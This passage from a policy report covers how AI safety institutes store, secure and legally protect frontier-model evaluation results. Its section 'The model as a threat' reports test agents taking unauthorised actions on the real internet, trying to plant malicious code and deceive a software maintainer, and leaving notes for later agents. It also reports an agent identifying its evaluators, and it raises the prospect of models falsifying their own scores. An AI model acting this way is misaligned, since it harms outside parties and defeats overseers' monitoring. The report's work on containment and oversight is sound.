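An evaluator can't lose what it never had, but too little access makes a test unreliable. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has. They combine the first two into three levels, which the RUSI taskforce also uses:

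| Level | Use of the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black box" | Send questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2, "grey box" | See some of the model's internal workings | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3, "white box" | See all of its internal workings | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

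Giving evaluators more access to a model makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also means a thief could steal more from them. For example, an evaluator with grey-box access may see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. These probabilities make scores more precise, but someone could also use them to work out the model's size and parts of its design.

Even black-box access, the lowest level, can be dangerous because the evaluator may be using a version of the model that never refuses. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to plan a cyber attack. An institute should therefore record both the access level and the state of the model's safeguards when it decides how carefully to guard a login.

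The time allowed for testing varies from none before release to more than 20 working days. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators have more time to fix faults and repeat runs in a longer test, but anyone who steals a login can also use it for longer.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the security risks with safeguards used in other industries. They favour structured access, in which an evaluator works through a controlled interface and can study a model's internals without receiving a copy. For sensitive documents, they suggest reading rooms on the developer's premises, where visitors are screened and escorted.

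Security measures cannot erase what evaluators remember, so those who work with several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. An institute could assign a separate team to each developer, but the teams might then run their tests differently, and someone would still have to see all the results to compare them.

### One store or several

Suppose any store of evaluation results has a 2% chance of a breach each year. An institute could keep the data from five developers in five separate stores or put everything in one:

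| | Five separate stores | One central store |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 9.6% | 2% |
| Average number of developers affected per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of losing all five developers' data in a year | about 3 in a billion | 2% |

If five developers' results are kept in separate stores, each with a 2% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵), assuming that breaches are independent. A single registry with the same 2% chance is less likely to lose anything, but a breach would expose all five developers, so the average loss is the same.

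The average treats five developers' data as worth five times as much as one developer's. The full set is probably worth more than that to a thief, because it also shows who is ahead and which weaknesses several models share. If one developer's data is worth 1, the full set is worth 8, and each store has a 2% risk of theft a year, the expected annual loss is 0.10 with five separate stores and 0.16 with a central one. The institute would have to reduce the central store's risk to 1.25% to make the two losses equal.

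Keeping evaluation results in a single registry might lower the risk of a breach, since one security team can watch one store more closely than five. But a more valuable store also attracts more determined attackers, so the risk could just as easily rise.

Five stores also provide less protection if they share a weakness. Suppose half of each store's 2% risk comes from a login system that all five use. The chance of a thief breaking into that system and taking everything would be 1% a year, so splitting the data would only halve the risk of losing it all. To get the full benefit, the institute would need separate administrators, passwords and backups for each store.

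Developers would still keep their own records, so a central registry would hold a second copy of their results. If that copy is as secure as the original, contributing to the registry roughly doubles the chance that a developer's results leak.

The institute can reduce that risk by centralising only the scores, settings and task-level results that analysts need to compare models. It can keep transcripts and test questions in separate stores with different encryption keys. The institute should keep logins for the models out of all these stores. Someone who broke into the registry could still see which developer was ahead, but could not learn how to carry out an attack.

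### The model as a threat

In an analysis published in May 2026, Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that a model can misbehave on its own, but they focus on what people do. Two months later, models in one of UK AISI's cyber tests took action against people outside the test.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge, with seven models and two simulated networks. In ten runs, an AI agent took unauthorised actions on the real internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

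These numbers do not show how often either model would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort. That agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them, so the runs were not independent. The test was also unusual because UK AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, although agents with the right instructions sometimes misbehaved too. UK AISI could not tell when the agent understood that its actions were real.

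No agent attacked UK AISI's own systems or tried to break out of the test environment, so the incident was not a breach of stored results. But the activity went unnoticed for three days, from 25 July to 28 July, when UK AISI discovered it and contained it within about an hour. A thief could copy a registry of scores in far less than three days. The institute had no system designed to watch this evaluation as it ran, so the incident was detected only through general security monitoring.

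The agents' shared accounts and files may also make the records inaccurate. If an agent solves a task with help that an earlier agent left behind, its score is too high. An institute needs to protect results from contamination as well as theft, and it should mark any affected runs.

A model can also gather information about the institute that is testing it. In April 2026 AISI reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred one operator's identity and reconstructed part of AISI's research history. A model that detects it is in a government test might behave differently, and if it has internet access it could reveal what it has found.

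UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. By 1 October it had finished the first phase of its security work, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had made three changes it promised in August:

- Staff control internet access more tightly and have to justify granting it.
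- Monitoring takes place during a run, so that the institute can flag or block an unauthorised action as it happens.
- Test designers assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and limit in advance what it could do.

The new internet controls could make tests less realistic, because a human attacker could use the whole internet. Scores may also fall after October if models can no longer download a useful tool, which would distort trends in the scores.

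Security cannot depend on telling a model to behave. In the faulty Irregular tests, the prompt wrongly told Anthropic's models that they had no internet access. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that three models reached real organisations and responded differently. Opus 4.7 identified its target as real and continued. Mythos 5 also identified its target as real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped on its own, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

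Australian government guidance published in November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends logins that expire quickly, limited permissions and emergency shutdown procedures that staff have practised.

An institute also has to consider whether a model could break into its registry. Two OpenAI models took over UK AISI's Zero Energy network, but no security staff were watching it and some Windows protections were off, so a real institute should be harder to attack. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but said it changed the risk for all of them.

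The safest arrangement is no connection between the test machines and the registry. If the institute wants results to arrive automatically, it could use a one-way link that lets a test machine send new records but not read or change existing ones. Staff would still need to check each record, since a model that had tampered with its own test could send a false score.

### What the safeguards cost in outside checking

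Each employee should be able to open only the records they need for their work. A biology specialist has no reason to read transcripts from cyber evaluations, and few people need to see every developer's scores. The RUSI taskforce and Charnock et al. both recommend this.

Limiting access to people who need a record means fewer people can spot a mistake. If a fault in the test harness affected all five developers' results, five separate teams might each see one strange score and miss the pattern. An institute could let a quality team search the settings of every record without showing them the answers. Almost no outside researchers need a record to run the institute's tests, so the rule would exclude independent reviewers unless the institute counted checking results as a legitimate need.

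Under separation of duties, a thief with one stolen login could do little. For example, one person can request a copy of sensitive records while another approves it and a third controls the encryption keys. If two employees each have a 1% chance of losing control of their login in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance that both do in the same year is 0.01%.

This rule need not reduce outside checking, and the institute could have an outsider approve large exports. But the rule slows the work, which matters when a developer allows less than a week for a test. The institute would need a quick procedure for emergencies and somebody to review its use afterwards.

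An audit log shows who opened, copied or changed each record. If records are stolen, the log can show which ones, so the institute can warn the right developer, but it can't prevent the theft. The log has to be stored where the people it covers can't edit it.

Logs could let an outside auditor confirm that staff followed the access rules, or that nobody changed a score after a minister complained, without reading any dangerous answers. Publishing the logs would be risky, however, because their dates and file names could reveal that a developer had an unreleased model.

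Limiting how long an institute keeps transcripts reduces how many can be stolen. An institute that makes 10,000 transcripts a year could lose 50,000 to a thief if it keeps them for five years, but at most 10,000 if it keeps them for one. The taskforce recommends that evaluators have rules for storing and retaining transcripts, and that contracts require them to destroy a developer's data.

But early deletion can destroy the evidence of a mistake. After the July incident, UK AISI began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. Anthropic found its own three cases the same way. Neither could have done this without the old records. Outsiders who question a score also need the transcript to see whether the model cheated or the grader made an error.

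A sensible compromise is to keep scores and settings indefinitely and move older transcripts to storage with no network connection. Before deleting any transcripts, the institute could ask an independent reviewer to check a sample of them, and it could keep the reviewer's findings. This would preserve some evidence that the scores were right, though nobody could grade the deleted runs again.

CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, which normally restrict entry to people with security clearance and keep computers off the public internet. Secrecy laws also penalise leaks. Classified environments suit tests that use intelligence about real weapons programmes or attackers, which an institute could not safely put on an ordinary system.

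Testing on an isolated network also creates risks. A closed model usually runs on its developer's servers, so the government may need to hold a copy of its parameters to test it in isolation. If that copy were stolen, the theft could not be undone. Isolation can also lower the scores of a model that normally searches the web, because it cannot do so during the test.

Classification also limits outside checking more than the other safeguards do. Academics and journalists can't see the evidence, and a partner institute may need a special agreement to receive it. If the developer's engineers lack clearance, even they may be unable to read a finding about their own model, which could delay a fix.

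An institute can reduce these drawbacks by classifying only the parts of a record that need it. The secret questions, transcripts and intelligence could stay in the classified environment, while the model version, number of tasks, computing budget and, where safe, a rounded score go into the ordinary registry. Reviewers with clearance but no role in the test could check the classified material. Everyone else would have to rely on the reviewers' findings without being able to redo the analysis.

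## The legal basis for collecting results and keeping them confidential

A developer's consent allows an institute to obtain a result, but it may not be enough to keep that result secret. Freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask a government body for its records, and the institute can refuse only if an exemption covers the record.

### The American agreements with developers

The American institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each one as a Memorandum of Understanding (MOU) that gives the institute access to major new models before and after release. An MOU usually records what two parties intend to do, and often neither can enforce it in court.

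In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated its two older agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to match the commerce secretary's directions and the president's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said that the older agreements "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

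CAISI had no permanent legal standing at the time. Some members of Congress had drafted bills to write it into law, but none had passed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The government could therefore end the testing programme without asking Congress, and a developer could probably leave it without penalty.

The United States once had a compulsory scheme. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make companies report the red-team results of their largest models. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

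The present agreements allow limited sharing of results outside CAISI. NIST said in May 2026 that evaluators from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. In 2024 NIST also planned to work closely with the British institute when giving feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST has not said whether the renegotiated agreements still allow that collaboration.

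### American freedom-of-information exemptions

Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act is the obvious basis for withholding developers' data. It covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained "from a person", which includes a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for data on how much each shop took in food stamps, the Supreme Court ruled that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too.

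This protects what a developer tells an institute, but it may not protect the institute's own findings. In 2010 a federal appeals court ordered the Federal Reserve to disclose details of its emergency loans to banks. The court held that the Federal Reserve had generated the information by making the loans, and so had not obtained it from the borrowers.

CAISI could have the same problem with a test score. In the sample record for Developer B's unreleased model, the developer supplied the checkpoint date and the state of the safeguards, so Exemption 4 should cover them. The 50% score came from the institute's own test. CAISI could argue that the score reveals something about a confidential product the developer supplied, but it could not be sure of winning.

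Other exemptions cover some of the remaining material. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 5 covers some internal government documents, mainly advice and opinions, so it would protect a memo on whether to warn ministers more readily than a table of scores.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner, would give much better protection. The law governing these agreements has its own secrecy rules. The laboratory must not disclose confidential commercial information it receives from the partner. If the joint work produces new information that would have been confidential had it come from the partner, the laboratory can also withhold it from freedom-of-information requests for up to five years. Under a CRADA, CAISI could protect Developer B's score as well as the checkpoint date.

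The agreements with developers appear not to be CRADAs. NIST called the 2024 agreements MOUs, and Axios' report shows the term was still in use in 2026. NIST did use the word CRADA for its agreement with OpenMined, and it required members of its AI safety consortium to sign a CRADA. But a company can have both an MOU and a CRADA, and NIST's announcements do not rule that out.

The five-year limit would matter little for scores, since few rivals will care in 2031 how a model from 2026 performed. It would matter more for transcripts, which can contain instructions for making a toxin that would still work after the limit expires.

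Test questions are harder to keep confidential, because the government often writes them itself and they are not commercial. Agencies used to withhold sensitive internal material under Exemption 2. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court limited that exemption to personnel matters and ruled that the Navy could not use it to withhold maps of where it stored explosives. An institute with dangerous biology questions may now have to classify them to be confident of keeping them secret.

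People use the law to ask for the institute's records. In April 2024 the journalist Todd Feathers requested the minutes and agendas of the consortium's meetings. NIST sent him some documents in an interim response, according to the correspondence in *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas* (Feathers, 2024).

The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose companies' confidential information without legal authority. Offenders face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs.

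### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that created a second, more secret route for test results. The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and which models qualify.

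Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. That limited release may come well before the public one.

Participation is voluntary. The order bars using its section on frontier models to require a licence or approval for new models. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* suggests that companies may take part anyway, to build credibility with the government and influence which partners get early access. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it creates significant government machinery for reviewing models before release.

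The order protects confidentiality better than an ordinary MOU in one respect, because the benchmark is classified and Exemption 1 should cover its results. The order also requires "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. But its final section denies companies any right to enforce it against the government, so a developer whose results leaked would have to rely on another law or on the terms it had agreed to.

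Those terms are not public, and the White House does not plan to publish details of the framework it finalised in August, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Semafor's columnist notes that nobody approves drugs or tests cars by secret methods, but he thinks the government has good reason to hide what it learns about cyber attack and defence. That justifies keeping the tests and results secret, but it is a weaker reason for hiding the rules on who may see a company's data and how long the government may keep it.

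The order could also split the American results between two holders. NIST has a consulting role through the commerce secretary, but the order doesn't require the NSA to give CAISI its scores. If the NSA tests one developer's model and CAISI tests another's, neither agency can compare the models unless the two share results and test under similar conditions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the concern that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

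### Voluntary reports of incidents

In October 2026 the government also asked for information about tests that go wrong. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. It defines a control incident as an event in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that break the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

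If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it would not count as a control incident. A database using this definition would show how often agents exceed their limits on their own, but not how often outsiders manipulate them.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says organisations should first make any legally required reports, then voluntarily send details of incidents and near-misses to CAISI and the NSA. The reports should explain what the agent did and why, not only which systems it reached. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies also want companies to tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

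A company might hesitate to report even under a voluntary scheme. National Law Review expects courts to use the practices as a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably. It also expects the definitions to shape what opponents in a lawsuit can demand. The practices do not address legal privilege, which protects some communications with lawyers. The article therefore advises companies to have lawyers direct some investigations, which could reduce what companies are willing to share with CAISI.

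### The EU's powers

The EU's AI Office can obtain evaluation results without a developer's consent. Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must document how it tested the model and what it found, and give the documents to the AI Office on request. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also carry out evaluations, including adversarial tests, and report serious incidents.

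Article 91 lets the European Commission, of which the AI Office is part, demand these documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also use Article 92 to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can demand access to the model through the developer's servers or other technical means, including source code.

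A company that refuses or supplies misleading information can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026.

Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, public security and the Commission's investigations. Anyone can request EU documents under a separate 2001 law. The EU can refuse if disclosure would harm public security. It can also refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure.

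Article 78 also limits what a registry could collect and keep. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. If the AI Office obtained a score to check whether one company had complied with the Act, it might have to delete the score when the case closed. Tracking a trend across the sector requires scores from several years, and the AI Office would have a stronger case for keeping them if it had requested them to monitor systemic risk over time.

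The Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it adequately. These regulators could include a foreign safety institute, but UK AISI and CAISI are not regulators in the usual sense, so the two sides might need to settle whether these institutes qualify.

### Model reports under the Code of Practice

Much of what the AI Office receives should come through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way.

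Signatories to the safety chapter must send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk by the time they put it on the market. They can take up to 15 more working days if they are acting in good faith and submit an interim report. The full report covers the company's evaluations and why it considers the risks acceptable. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

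The samples let the AI Office check whether a low score came from a weak model or a bad test, but five are too few to estimate a rate. If a model cheated in 10% of runs, a random set of five would contain no cheating 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

A report from each signatory would give the AI Office something close to the registry McKernon and colleagues proposed, and the results would be just as hard to compare. The office could use Article 92 to run the same test on every model, but only if it could justify each evaluation on grounds the Act allows.

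Whether the AI Act applies also depends on whether a model is placed on the European market. If a company releases a model only to approved American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, the AI Office may have no power to demand it.

### Britain's voluntary system

The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but Britain still has no frontier AI law. UK AISI therefore relies on agreements with companies. Microsoft announced one in May 2026, on the same day as its agreement with CAISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. A company would break no British AI law by withdrawing, or by complying with a request from Washington to withhold a model, as the press reported in September 2026.

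UK AISI is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to its records. Five exemptions matter most:

| Section | What it protects | Can the public interest override it? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information from, or about, the security and intelligence agencies | No |
| 24 | Other information, where national security requires it | Yes |
| 27 | International relations, including confidential information from another state | Yes |
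| 41 | Information from someone else, if disclosure would be a breach of confidence that they could sue over | Not under the Act, though courts consider it when they define a breach |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes |

Section 41 has the same gap as the American Exemption 4, because it covers only information that the institute "obtained" from another person. A developer's description of its model qualifies, but a score from UK AISI's own test may not, unless it would reveal something the developer had said in confidence. The institute would probably withhold the score under section 43, which would require it to show that secrecy serves the public better than disclosure. That is easy to argue for an unreleased model but harder once the model is on sale, particularly if the score shows a danger to the public.

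Whether a record is protected from disclosure can depend on its source. If CAISI sends UK AISI a score in confidence, section 27 of the Freedom of Information Act may protect it. If the score comes from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, section 23 protects it completely. A registry should therefore record how it received each result, for legal as well as statistical reasons.

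### State laws in America

California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, and Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. Its strictest rules cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

When these companies release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These confidential summaries could give the state early information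 about unreleased models, but they need not include individual test results.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both the incident reports and the internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first seriously consider trade secrets and security. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

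From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents each year. Few companies meet the revenue threshold, so readers may still guess who was involved, especially if the press has already covered the incident. The office can leave out details that would expose trade secrets or endanger the public, but if there are only a handful of incidents, it may have to leave out most of the useful information.

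New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large developers similar to those covered by California's law. They must publish their safety plans and report any incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish annual reports. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's general records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and any other business records whose release would seriously harm a company's competitive position.

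Congress could override parts of these laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has since outlined a version that would keep state laws with stronger protections than the federal law.

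### The regimes compared

| Regime | Duty to submit | Recipient | Secrecy | Onward sharing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISI agreements | None | CAISI | Freedom-of-information exemptions; classification for some tests | Other US agencies; planned work with UK institute in 2024 | None announced |
| US: June 2026 order | None | Federal government, with the NSA deciding which models qualify | Classified benchmark; unpublished nondisclosure terms | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" | None |
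| US: October 2026 practices | None beyond existing law | CAISI and the NSA | Freedom-of-information exemptions | Affected parties; the public where appropriate | None |
| EU AI Act | Documents and model access on request; incident reports for systemic-risk models | European Commission, mainly the AI Office | Article 78 | National authorities; foreign regulators that agree to protect it | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
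| UK | None | UK AISI | Freedom-of-information exemptions | Depends on each agreement | None |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of internal-use risk, usually quarterly; incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records law | Legislature, governor, federal and state agencies | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Incident reports within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Exemptions in general records law | Annual public reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

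The governments with the most testing experience have the weakest powers to demand results. UK AISI and CAISI have tested dozens of models with developers' consent, while California can fine a company but receives only summaries. Only the EU, among the jurisdictions in the table, can force a developer to let the government run its own test.

### Does compulsion produce better data?

Supporters of compulsory testing argue that a voluntary system misses any developer that opts out. Representative Josh Gottheimer made this case in November 2026, adding that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes his American AI Security Act, which would require developers, before releasing a covered model, to give the NSA access to it and information about its training and safety tests.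 The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more.

The opposing argument is that developers will submit only what the law demands. Their most useful help, such as conversations with their testers or a guide to their harness, is hard to write into a statute. A law that requires developers to provide a version of a model without safeguards can't easily make their engineers mention that it performs badly with a certain prompt. If the duty covers only results that already exist, a company can also avoid awkward results by not running the test.

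The earlier example of five developers with scores of 80, 60, 50, 40 and 30 shows how the two problems compare. Suppose that under a compulsory system all five take part but help less with elicitation, so that every score comes out 10% too low:

| | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 80 | 52 |
| Voluntary, and the leader refuses | 60 | 45 |
| Voluntary, and the weakest developer refuses | 80 | 57.5 |
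| Compulsory, with every score 10% too low | 72 | 46.8 |

If the leading developer would otherwise refuse, compulsion gives a better estimate of the most capable model unless it lowers that developer's score by more than 25%. If only the weakest developer would refuse, the voluntary system gives the exact highest score, and compulsion makes the estimate worse. An institute that mainly wants to spot dangerous capabilities should therefore care more about whether the leading developers take part than about how many developers do.

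There is little direct evidence on how much compulsion would reduce developers' candour. Voluntary agreements have produced deep access, including to models with their safeguards removed. But all the leading American developers joined when the government was also a customer and could restrict their products, so fear of harsher measures may partly explain their cooperation. At least one developer accepts some compulsion. Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress that would require the largest companies to test their models and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed an extreme, near-term risk.

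Developers' candour probably depends more on what the government can do with a bad result than on whether reporting is compulsory. Under Gottheimer's bill, a company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, so a frank answer could delay its product. In the EU, a frank answer could be used as evidence to justify a fine. CAISI and UK AISI have no such powers, so developers have less reason to hide things from them.

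Aviation has a precedent for confidential reporting. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report their own safety mistakes, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them. NASA took over collecting the reports the following year, and it removes the names before anyone else sees them. The FAA agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. The scheme is voluntary, but its protections could also apply to compulsory reports.

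Congress combined mandatory reporting with confidentiality in a 2022 law on cyber attacks against critical infrastructure. The law requires companies to report a serious attack within 72 hours, exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests, and limits regulators' use of them against the company. The law has not yet been tested in practice, because the White House was still reviewing the final rule on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits* (2026). *One report, many missions*, an opinion article in SC Media, argues that these protections should stay with a report when one agency passes it to another. An AI registry would need the same rule, because a developer that trusts CAISI may not trust every agency CAISI works with.

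A new law could also exclude evaluations altogether. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill excludes anything that happens during red teaming or other structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, a breach that began during an internal evaluation.

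It is unclear which of these bills, if any, will pass. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

A sensible law would require developers to report a few easily checked facts, such as which models they have trained, which versions they have tested and how those versions scored on a few standard tests. It would forbid regulators to punish a company for honestly reporting a bad score, but keep penalties for false or missing reports. Developers could continue to help with elicitation and to share unfinished checkpoints and their engineers' suspicions under voluntary agreements. The protection should cover only the act of reporting, because officials would still need to be able to stop a dangerous release.

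## Who should hold the results, and how independent the holder must be

Developers that honestly report bad results, ministers who act on the figures, and foreign institutes that receive them must all trust the holder. That is hard if someone with a stake in the results can put pressure on the holder.

### Three kinds of independence

An independent holder can test a model, record the result and pass it on without permission from anyone who would gain from a different result, which could include developers, ministers and intelligence agencies. They can bias the records without falsifying a score by influencing which tests count, which results come out and when.

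Developers have leverage because an institute without legal powers needs their cooperation. Suppose a company can always ask for a second test of a dangerous capability on new tasks, and the institute keeps only the lower score. If each test has a standard error of 8.2 points, as in the sample record, the recorded score will on average be 8.2/√π, or 4.6 points, too low, even if both tests were run properly. The registry would show many replaced records for that company, nearly all with a lower score than the original.

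Ministers may want results that suit their policies. Suppose an institute tests five domestic and five foreign models and publishes results for only four, all foreign. If it had chosen the four at random, all would be foreign only 2.4% of the time. The institute may have promised confidentiality to domestic companies, so this would not prove that ministers interfered. An analyst would need to know why the institute withheld each result.

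An intelligence agency may want to keep a software flaw or a way around a model's safeguards secret in order to exploit it. Cyber findings would then reach the developer later than biology findings, or never. Cyber records might also disappear from the ordinary registry as the work moved to classified systems.

These patterns would be visible only if the sample record also included the date the institute told the developer and the reason for any decision not to publish. Someone outside the institute would also need access to the records.

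### CAISI in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

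The White House also restricted what CAISI could tell the public. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with the three companies on 5 May but removed the page within a week. According to anonymous sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the president's executive order, though internal testing continued.

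Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) overstated the case in November when it reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and UK AISI and CAISI released their assessment of Kimi K3 six days later. The centre's news list on NIST's website also has a later item about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

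All three items concern Chinese models, and the assessments include American ones only for comparison. The same was true of CAISI's two DeepSeek reports from before the halt, so the halt did not create this pattern. The public doesn't know whether the halt stopped any reports on American models.

Even the reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited press reports that CAISI no longer published results on content manipulation. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was to study whether Chinese models followed the party's talking points and to publish evaluations "as appropriate", which lets the government decide to publish nothing. Khanna also asked why the White House had ousted both directors, although in Fall's case the public evidence shows only a resignation.

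CAISI seems to have had little influence on the government's most important decisions about models that year. It apparently tested one of Anthropic's restricted models days before the company took it offline in June. But Transformer attributes the decision to restrict Mythos and Fable to a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the former AI adviser David Sacks. CAISI also had only a peripheral role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Better records would not have given CAISI more influence, because no one had to consult them.

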